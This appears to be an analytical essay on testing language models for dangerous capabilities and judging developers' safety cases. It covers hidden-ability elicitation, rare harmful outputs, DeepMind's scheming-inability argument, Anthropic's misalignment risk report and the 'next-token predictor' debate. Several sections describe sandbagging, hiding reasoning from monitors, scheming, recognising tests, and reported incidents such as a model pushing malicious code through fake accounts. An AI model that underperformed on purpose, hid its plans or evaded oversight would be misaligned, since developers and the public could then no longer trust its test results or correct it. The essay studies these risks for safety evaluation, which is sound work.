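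Greenblatt and colleagues also measured how much elicitation misses by hiding abilities in models. They trained each model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they used standard methods to try to recover the full ability without the password. The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, finding faults in code and answering multiple-choice questions. The main models had about seven billion weights.

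Fine-tuning on good worked answers was very effective. A single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples from one subject usually unlocked others as well, even when the researchers had locked the subjects with different passwords. Scores came close to what the model achieved with the password for code and mathematics, but not for finding faults in code, however many examples the researchers used.

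When the worked answers came from a weaker model, the locked model did better than that model but often remained far below its real ability, and adding more examples did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude.

They also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can supply a good answer but a program can recognise one. In each of the main version's 50 rounds, the model produced 640 answers and the researchers trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding, where the locked model already got some answers right. It did much worse in mathematics, because the weak model that the locked one imitated almost never solved a problem, which left almost no correct answers for training to reinforce.

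That result is a problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because elicitation works best when testers have expert answers to train on, and there are none for a weapon nobody has built or a research problem nobody has solved. Harding and Sharadin add that some abilities are too dangerous to train a model for, even as a test. In both situations, detection may be much less likely than it was in these experiments.

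Natural cases may well be harder still, because a real model may conceal an ability in a more complicated way than behind a password. The researchers had also trained their models to do the hidden task well, which probably made the ability easier to recover. When they locked some very small models from the start of training, unlocking them took two to four times as much data, though still not much. The experiments give good reason to trust fine-tuning with expert examples to reveal hidden abilities, and much less reason to trust prompting alone.

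### Rare successes

So far an ability has been something a model either has or lacks. Many models succeed at a task occasionally, and a short test can miss this completely. By the arithmetic for counting clean responses given earlier, zero successes in *n* independent trials leave room, at 95% confidence, for a success rate of up to about 3/*n*. After 300 failures in a row, the rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a million attempts would bring 10,000 successes. (It could also be zero, since the calculation gives only an upper limit.)

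A model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time lacks that capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense, because it doesn't succeed reliably. But they distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do by using it. An attacker can run each piece of code a model writes, see whether it works, and easily discard 99 failures. A novice with 100 laboratory protocols, one of them correct, has no such easy way to find it. The same success rate could therefore be alarming in a hacking test and nearly harmless in a biology test.

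Researchers sometimes treat low success rates as zero. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training improves reasoning, counts a problem as out of a model's reach if the model never solves it in 128 tries. That result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The cut-off is reasonable for comparing models before and after training, but it is far too loose for ruling out danger. At a 2.3% success rate, an attacker with 100 tries has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

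Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing a model once per request can miss harmful replies it sometimes gives. They put 313 harmful requests, with no tricks in the wording, to five small, safety-trained open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

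A program graded the answers, and even rare grading errors would add up across 10,000 answers per request. If it wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of requests would appear to produce harm. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader is more accurate than that, unless its errors depend heavily on the model. The experiment also measures how often models comply, not how much they know, so it is better evidence about refusals than about incapacity. Still, it is a reason not to conclude from a handful of samples that a model will never give a harmful answer.

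Drawing ten thousand samples per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also developed a method that needs fewer. They alter the model's internal activity to make it more likely to comply, sample answers from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

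To make their forecasts of the worst result among many different prompts, Jones and colleagues convert each test prompt's probability *p* of producing the bad behaviour to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. According to extreme value theory, the highest score among *n* prompts should increase roughly linearly with log *n*. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

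They used 900 prompts about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the worst case among 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give false reassurance. Across all the settings for this kind of forecast, the method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

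Forecasts of this kind assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source. This is reasonable for ordinary customers but not for attackers, who change their approach when it fails. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A tester who runs one prompt three hundred times therefore learns much less about the model than about that prompt.

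### When a model may be holding back

All these calculations assume that the model is not sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. A developer could make a model do this, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from inspectors. Researchers also worry that a model could do it on its own, if it had its own goals and recognised that a poor score would serve them.

To do so only when it mattered, a model would have to know when it was being tested, and as noted earlier, models now regularly do. Many tests are easy to recognise. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, describe a typical question in which a model is told that a company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent at work in the same company would see messages about lunch,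 a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade, and would have to work out for itself that it was being replaced and could copy itself. They conclude that a model's answers to such questions are unlikely to be representative of its behaviour as an agent. The question is also much easier to recognise as a test than the agent's situation would be.

Harding and Sharadin's behavioural check for whether a model is trying to do a task would not catch a model that carefully fails on purpose. Suppose a model always adds correctly and then reports a number that is one too high. Its answer changes when 23 becomes 24 and stays the same when "plus" replaces "+", so by this check it is trying to add and failing. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that behaviour may not settle what a model is trying to do, and that researchers may have to look at its internal computations.

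Sandbagging lowers the chance that testing would reveal an ability, so the earlier calculation can account for it. If a model with the ability had a 10% chance of sandbagging successfully, the test's chance of detecting the ability would fall from 95% to 85.5%, and the probability that the model has the ability despite a clean result would rise from 1.2% to 3.5%. With a 50% chance of successful sandbagging, that probability would be 11.6%. Fine-tuning on good answers is a partial remedy, because it rewards the model for doing its best. Greenblatt and colleagues' results are encouraging, but their models had no strategy for resisting the training.

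Suspicion that a model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) can make its failure on a test uninformative, but it cannot make the failure evidence of danger. A model without the ability will fail every time, and a model with the ability can't fail more often than that. So even if every capable model deliberately failed every time, a failure would leave the probability that the model has the ability at its initial 20%.

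## How strong are the fullest published arguments that a model is safe?

A developer who argues that a model is safe because it failed a test of dangerous capabilities also needs premises about what a catastrophe would require and where people will use the model. A safety case states these premises and the evidence for each. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power keep safety cases up to date for as long as a system runs, but the practice is new for language models.

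Two of the most detailed examples are Google DeepMind's 2025 argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro and the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. Both are about how much harm a model could do if it were misaligned, meaning that it acted against its developer's intentions. They do not cover misuse by people.

### DeepMind's inability argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. An outside team took the argument apart in 2026. As Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, it has two premises:

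1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need stealth equal to that of the most skilled people, and also basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the model could not cause severe harm whatever its goals were, so we don't need to know them. Even if the tests failed to detect the model's capacity for stealth, its lack of situational awareness would still be enough to prevent severe harm.

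Phuong and colleagues support the premise about what harm requires by comparing models with employees. They reason that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The argument therefore depends on people watching the model as well as on the model's inability. Clymer and colleagues call an argument that relies on such oversight a control argument.

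DeepMind used 16 tests to assess the premise about Gemini's abilities. Five measured stealth, including whether a model could hide a forbidden action or influence someone's decision unnoticed. The other eleven measured situational awareness, mostly by checking whether a model would notice that something about its own set-up was preventing it from finishing a task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tests overall, and it did not reliably show situational awareness on the others. However, in one stealth test, models changed people's decisions without detection in 35 to 56% of attempts.

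The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or four person-months in all. They set out to show that the system was not safe, to counteract the bias of people assessing their own product. They had little contact with DeepMind and no access to unpublished evidence.

The reviewers found that DeepMind's case left its main terms vague. It did not define "severe harm", and DeepMind elsewhere left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers had to supply their own definition: more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind also did not specify whether "the model" included the tools, memory and other software around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers sketched a realistic system with eleven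 components, and the tests covered only the language model.

DeepMind was also vague about how long its conclusion would hold. It expected the conclusion to apply to "immediate successors" within four months, but gave no measurable sign that would show it had expired. Meanwhile, its developers were presumably working on planning and awareness of context, which make a model more useful but also undermine the safety case. DeepMind wrote "almost certainly incapable" in the abstract and the stronger "could not" in the diagram of the argument, without giving a numerical probability for either.

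### Do accidents count against a claim about scheming?

Barrett and colleagues' most striking objection is that people have done enormous damage without any stealth. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at a cost the reviewers put at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into use, sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. (By the reviewers' own definition, Knight Capital's loss was too small to be severe.)

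I think the examples are relevant even though nobody at either company was scheming, because DeepMind's premise is about what severe harm *requires*.

Someone who wanted to crash those computers could have sent the same update and would only have needed to pass it off as a mistake. A person with the right access can do billions of dollars of damage with a single approved change.

Accidents make sabotage look easier than it is. Companies ship vast numbers of updates, and only the rare disasters become famous. A saboteur has to cause a disaster on purpose, get it through the same checks and avoid suspicion beforehand. The CrowdStrike outage shows that severe harm can require less stealth than the most skilled people have, but it doesn't show how much less.

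An insider who causes harm deliberately is a better comparison. The reviewers briefly mention Société Générale, a French bank that lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 because one of its traders had concealed unauthorised bets. He needed some stealth, but not as much as the stealthiest people have.

How much these cases matter depends on the model's access, which DeepMind did not specify. A model that can change the code of Chrome or Android has something like CrowdStrike's update channel, but a model that drafts text for a person to check does not, so the premise could be true of one deployment and false of the other.

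A model without harmful goals but with too much access could also cause an accident like the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, and an argument about scheming does not cover this. The diagram's wording, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", makes the risk of accidents easy to forget.

The reviewers rated the tests themselves somewhat higher. They judged that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the skills DeepMind measured, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the skills that would matter in real use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one idea, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support, and two others gave weak evidence to the contrary. DeepMind had conceded that its human comparison scores were few and noisy.

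The reviewers judged the case as if it were meant to support a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as research. It is unusually clear as research, which is partly why they could find so many faults. They do not claim to have shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic could not make as simple an argument, because its models have known faults and extensive access to its own systems. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), a talk on the company's pilot report about Claude Opus 4, Samuel Bowman said that models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if they were not monitored. He found that the usual division of safety arguments into capability, alignment and control did not fit these models well. The report took six months, involved hundreds of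 people and ran to 60 pages.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. The constitution is the document that describes how Claude should behave. Mowshowitz notes that this definition excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Anthropic also lists eight pathways to catastrophe, from half-hearted work on safety research to undermining decisions inside major governments.

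Along these pathways, Anthropic sorts misalignment by whether anyone has reason to think it exists, and by whether it is pervasive or depends on context. Pervasive misalignment affects such a broad range of inputs that it should appear during training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment is narrow enough that testers could plausibly miss it. For each kind, the risk is a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

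| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement before anyone intervenes | Anthropic's judgement of mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Likely |

Two further claims are meant to fill the gaps in the argument: that the list of eight pathways is sufficient, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately causing misalignment.

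The formula is true by definition, so its result depends on the judgements put into it. Mowshowitz points out that, under these categories, the "context" that triggers bad behaviour could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such misalignment would count as context-dependent, the kind Anthropic is less confident about ruling out, even if it affected most real use.

He also rejects the claim about the eight pathways. Anthropic built its defences with those pathways in mind, so good defences against them are weak evidence of protection against a ninth that nobody thought of. He writes that the list would be strong evidence only if it were a "held out test set", meaning pathways that Anthropic had not considered when it designed its defences.

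### Why so much rests on Claim 1

Claim 1 in the report is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to judge and correct them. The evidence is that they do badly on tests that require them to reason without writing the reasoning down, leave things out of their written reasoning, or disguise what they do. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, although he has doubts about evidence from tests. He says Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

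Anthropic gives four reasons for its claim that unknown, pervasive misalignment is *very* unlikely. It says its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones both make such misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with training designed to produce misalignment and its review of how it trained the current models both make it "somewhat unlikely". Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But the first two both consist largely of not having seen misalignment, which is much weaker evidence if a model can hide it.

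Some invented numbers show how much Claim 1 matters. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being pervasively misaligned, and checks would catch the misalignment 95% of the time if the model cannot hide it but only 10% of the time if it can. By the formula for clean tests given earlier, a clean record lowers the 10% to about 0.6% if the model certainly cannot hide misalignment, to 1.5% if there is a 10% chance that it can, and to 5% if there is a 50% chance.

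With a 10% chance of hiding, two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from models that can hide, and later monitoring is least likely to stop those models. This supports Mowshowitz's objection to the "somewhat likely" in the table. If pervasive misalignment exists undetected, it has already got past Anthropic's checks, so there is little reason to expect the same checks to prevent the harm.

In 2025 Anthropic could also argue that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes. The eight main claims of August 2026 don't include this, so the safety argument depends more on the models' inability to hide.

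### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's verdicts have become less reassuring as its models have improved. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the company's verdict on Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low but not negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic called the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low but higher than for previous models, and said it would need to speed up work on mitigations to keep risks low. In August it raised the estimate to "low", and Axios reported that it cited the recent cybersecurity incidents.

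According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's claims about the covered pathways still imply a "very low" risk, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain of those claims. He agrees, and says he would have chosen "low" even if he had accepted every claim.

Anthropic lists four limitations, three of which are ways it could have missed a problem. The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, they may recognise tests more often than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The fourth is that the relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

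The report includes a review by Claude. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that Anthropic's training may have fitted its models to the alignment assessment. Claude's approval would be weak evidence, since a misaligned model could also approve, but people can check a criticism themselves.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and say that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who rely only on the report can check whether its conclusions follow from its premises, but not whether the monitoring works as described. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists METR as questioning the risk report's methodology.

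Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. METR reports that Anthropic made no redactions and that no conclusions changed. METR has also published unfavorable verdicts on Anthropic before. It wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. METR agreed with the August edition of that section that the risk was low, and this agreement counts for more than a verdict based on the report alone because METR had also seen private data.

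### When "we would have seen it" is a good argument

If a model had crashed 8.5 million computers, everyone would know. That inference is sound because the damage would be visible even if the model tried to hide it. The argument that we would have seen any plan for sabotage in the model's reasoning is weaker, because it assumes the model could not keep the plan out of its written reasoning.

A developer is reasoning in a circle if it trusts a model's written reasoning because the model cannot hide anything, and believes the model cannot hide anything because its written reasoning shows nothing suspicious. Anthropic avoids this simple circle by testing covert abilities separately. But those tests work only if the model tries its best, and a model with strong covert abilities might not try its best on them.

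Barrett and colleagues find the same problem in DeepMind's safety case. Only a model with some situational awareness could deliberately fail a test of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have failed because it has none or because it has enough to fail on purpose, and the scores could look the same either way. Deliberate failure could also make the stealth and awareness tests unreliable together, which would leave the argument without a backup.

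One way to address this is to measure how well the checks work on models known to be misaligned. Anthropic has done some of this in experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, though deliberately created problems may be easier to spot than those that arise on their own. Another is to track successive models. If covert ability grows gradually, a model just acquiring it should sometimes slip up, but this approach offers little protection if the ability appears suddenly.

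Someone also has to look for incidents, and a search can miss some. Anthropic reported three cybersecurity incidents after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. While gathering material for METR in August, staff found those transcripts and a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

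Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is much better evidence than the first search, but four known cases are a small test. Finding all four shows, at 95% confidence, only that the search catches at least 47% of such cases. Anthropic also knew about all four when it ran the search.

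The incident was missed because nobody had searched those transcripts, so it is not evidence against Claim 1. It is still a reason not to rely on Claim 1 alone, because a model's inability to hide helps only if someone checks the place where it acts.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested, and the improvement supports a safety case only to the extent that it came from training.

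### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

A safety case gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters most when the stated risk is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

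Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 1%. The chance that it is unsound adds 1% of 1%, or one in ten thousand, to the roughly one in a million from the case where it is sound. The total risk is therefore about a hundred times the stated figure, and about 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

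A 1% chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and retraction catches only serious and noticeable flaws. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

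If an unsound argument puts the risk at one in a million, it can have overestimated the risk by at most one in a million, but it may have underestimated it by far more. With a moderate estimate, the error could as easily be in either direction, and the correction is small anyway.

According to Ord and colleagues, an argument can fail because its theory is inadequate, its model of the particular case is inadequate, or its calculation is mistaken. In DeepMind's argument, the theory is that severe harm requires great stealth and situational awareness. The model of the case covers what the system includes and where it runs, and the test scores serve as the calculation. More careful scoring would not resolve the reviewers' most serious objections, which concern the theory and the model of the case. If the theory and the model of the case each have a 90% chance of being adequate, and the calculation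 has a 99% chance of being correct, the whole argument has only about an 80% chance of being sound.

A second argument helps if it can hold when the first fails. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1%. But if both rely on the same assumption, such as that the model cannot hide what it is doing, and there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false, the chance that both fail is at least 5%.

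A model can be safe even if the argument for its safety is unsound, but the chance that an argument is unsound limits how small a risk it can establish on its own. For example, suppose a developer's argument has an 80% chance of being sound, and the developer wants to show that the total risk is below 0.1%. Even if there were no risk when the argument is sound, the developer would need to show that the risk is below 0.5% when it is unsound. That requires separate evidence, such as evidence that the model is kept away from systems where a single bad change could do severe harm.

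## Does knowing that a model only predicts the next word limit what it can do?

If the way a language model works were enough to rule out danger, nobody would need tests or safety cases. A popular argument holds that it is enough:

1. A language model is matrix arithmetic that outputs a probability for each possible next token.
2. Such a process has no understanding, goals or plans.
3. So it cannot be dangerous.

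A language model does use arithmetic to predict the next word. Concluding from this that the model isn't dangerous takes two more inferences: that a system working this way doesn't understand anything, and that a system without understanding isn't dangerous. Either inference could fail even if the other holds.

### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) make the most careful case that prediction is not understanding, in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Understanding an expression means working out what the speaker meant by it. They argue that text contains only the expressions, so a system trained only on text could not learn the relation, however much text it was given.

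Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus gets by with a compliment that B used in similar conversations. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" to anything. GPT-2, a model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it A's question.

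Bender and Koller made a prediction about ability as well as a claim about meaning. They expected that a model trained only on Java code could not work out what a Java program would output. Models now write working programs and have used them to break into real companies. But Bender and Koller allowed that a model could learn some meaning if its training data links text to something else, such as photographs or a program's correct outputs. Developers now train models on images and reward them for code that passes tests, so the argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to most current models, even if it is right about a model trained on text alone.

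Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the argument its best-known phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance). They argue that its output seems coherent because readers are used to looking for a speaker's intention and supply one themselves.

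In a more cautious version of the argument, someone who asks a bare model who first walked on the Moon is, in an important sense, asking which words would probably come next in human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both questions. But the model by itself cannot check its answer against the world, so it is misleading to say that it believes the answer. On this view, "believes" would apply better to a larger system that combined the model with a search engine or a camera.

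### One chess program, several true descriptions

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. At the computational level, a chess program takes a position and returns a move that should help it win. At the algorithmic level, it follows some procedure for choosing that move. At the implementation level, it is a processor adding, comparing and copying numbers.

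Knowing that a chess program only chooses moves, and does so only by adding, comparing and copying numbers, doesn't tell you whether you can beat it. That description fits a program that looks up each position in a huge table of memorised games, one that searches three moves ahead and picks the line that leaves it with the most valuable pieces, and one that beats the world champion. You could beat the first by playing something odd, so that the game leaves its table. Against the second, you would do better to set up a threat that takes four moves to appear.

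The same gap exists for language models. Their developers know the arithmetic and set the training task, but they didn't write the algorithm that training found. That algorithm may rely on memorised answers or on a procedure that also works on new cases, and the difference matters a great deal for what the model can do.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls it the "Redescription Fallacy" to argue that a system lacks an ability merely because it can also be described in simpler terms. Describing a piano as a set of hammers striking strings doesn't show that it can't produce harmony, and describing a brain as a collection of firing cells doesn't show that it can't think. To be valid, such an argument needs evidence that a system of that kind cannot have the ability.

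Saying that a model "understands biology" can be as hasty as saying that it is "only arithmetic", because high-level descriptions need evidence too. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of animals. The network may appear to have an abstract idea of an animal when it is only using other cues that happened to appear with animals in its training pictures.

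### What "just prediction" can mean

People who say a model just predicts the next word may be talking about its training objective, the form of its output or the computation it has learned.

The phrase "only predicts the next word" accurately describes the pre-training objective but leaves out the later reinforcement learning. Even in pre-training, the objective does not obviously limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote the text, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of doctors recording cases of a disease that nobody understands. They need only write down that a patient who farms bats came in with a cough and later had a fever. To predict the fever from the first half of the note, a reader would need to know something about the disease.

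A language model produces one token at a time, but its tokens can spell out any text, including a computer program or a command to another machine. The form of the output is a real limitation for some other networks, such as one that can only output the squares of a game board and so cannot write malicious software, whatever goes on inside it. Producing one token at a time also does not mean looking only one token ahead. A person types one letter at a time too, and the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word.

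The phrase "only predicts the next word" is least informative about the computation a model has learned. That computation could be a table of common word pairs or a method for doing arithmetic, as long as it lowered the error in training. According to Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Claude compares positions along curves in a six-dimensional space even to predict where a line of text will break.

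### What evolution and brains have in common with training

Alexander argues that people who call a model "just" a next-token predictor confuse the process that shaped it with what it does. Evolution shaped people by selecting for survival and reproduction, but someone solving a maths problem isn't thinking about either. He also draws a closer comparison with predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its mistakes. If the theory is right, people are predictors in this sense too, and children learn to add partly because adding helps them predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is".

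A related thought experiment replaces the network with a hundred thousand chimpanzees, kept apart from one another and asked to guess the next word in texts from the internet. Only the best 1% reproduce, and this continues for a trillion years. Early winners might guess "the" very often. Later ones might complete "the Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Eventually, selection might favour chimpanzees that can do mathematics, because that helps them guess the next word in texts about mathematics.

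These comparisons are good counterexamples to the idea that a system trained for only one thing can do only that thing. Humans, for example, can do algebra even though evolution selected only for reproductive success.

These analogies prove much less about any actual model. Selection for reproduction produced jellyfish as well as people, so a narrow objective can lead to general abilities but does not always do so. Whether it has in a given network depends on the network, the data and the amount of training. The chimpanzee story assumes that the process runs for a trillion years and that mutations can supply something like knowledge, whereas pre-training lasts weeks or months. A child also acts on the world and sees what happens, unlike a network trained on fixed text, although reinforcement learning narrows this difference.

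The comparisons also don't settle whether models have goals. A monk who takes a vow of celibacy shows that a creature's aims can depart from what evolution selected for. So training a model to predict text doesn't guarantee that prediction will be its only aim, but it doesn't show that the model has acquired any other aim either.

### A network that adds by turning in a circle

Small networks provide more direct evidence, because researchers can sometimes work out the whole algorithm a network uses. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

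Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the token that follows "a b =". It had only one layer, and its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those pairs and did badly on the others. Much later in training, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on pairs it had never seen, so it could no longer have been relying on memorised answers.

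When the researchers examined the weights, they found that the network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network then does the following:

1. It converts *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of the angles *wa* and *wb*.
2. It combines them to get the sine and cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*), using identities such as cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.
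3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*). This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

Adding 113 makes a whole number of full turns around the circle, which produces the return to 0. With only one value of *k*, the best wrong answer would score about 0.998, very close to the right answer's score. The network adds up the results from five values of *k*, which widens the gap because a wrong answer that scores well on one of them usually scores worse on the others.

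To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's computation. The network did no better than chance without the components for those five values, but its predictions improved slightly when they removed nearly everything else instead. Training the network to predict the token after the equals sign was enough to produce the algorithm, without anyone giving it a formula or information about circles.

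Knowing a model's training task completely would not be enough to tell which algorithm it learned. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changes to the training settings produced different mechanisms for modular addition.

An algorithm can also look messy because researchers are using the wrong mathematics to describe it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular *multiplication* turn it into addition by working with exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which equals 5. The networks had seemed to use a dense mixture of frequencies because researchers analysed them with a tool suited to adding the numbers themselves.

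### A network with a board inside it

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested whether a network trained only on lists of Othello moves would form an internal picture of the game. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. The network had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Its training data included no description of the board or of which squares were next to each other.

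The researchers trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They then chose one of the four possible opening moves and repeated the training without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of the possible games. The error rate was still 0.02%, so memorising whole games cannot explain the result.

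To look for a board, they trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe misread 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers tested whether the network used this board to choose its predictions. They altered the internal activity until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and let the network continue. If the network used the board, its predictions should now fit the edited position, and they did. Across 1,000 edits, the network wrongly included or left out an average of 0.12 moves per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions judged against the edited positions. The edits worked just as well on positions that no legal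 game could reach, where the average error was 0.06.

Simple probes, which take only a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, had misread more than 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that they failed because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Simple probes work with those categories, and researchers can change the network's record of the board by adding a list of numbers to its internal activity or subtracting one from it.

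### From small networks to large ones

These experiments refute the claim that next-token training can produce only memorised text or shallow statistics, because a single counterexample is enough to disprove such a general claim.

The Othello experiments don't show that a large language model has an equally accurate picture of chemistry, a company's computer network or the person it is talking to. An Othello position follows exactly from the moves, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. Ordinary text gives an incomplete and sometimes false account of the world. Li and colleagues left open whether their results would carry over to natural language. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use many more mechanisms to solve much harder tasks, and that even their small network took a lot of manual work to analyze. The Othello network also had no evident goal of winning.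 It had learned from random games and predicted legal moves, not good ones.

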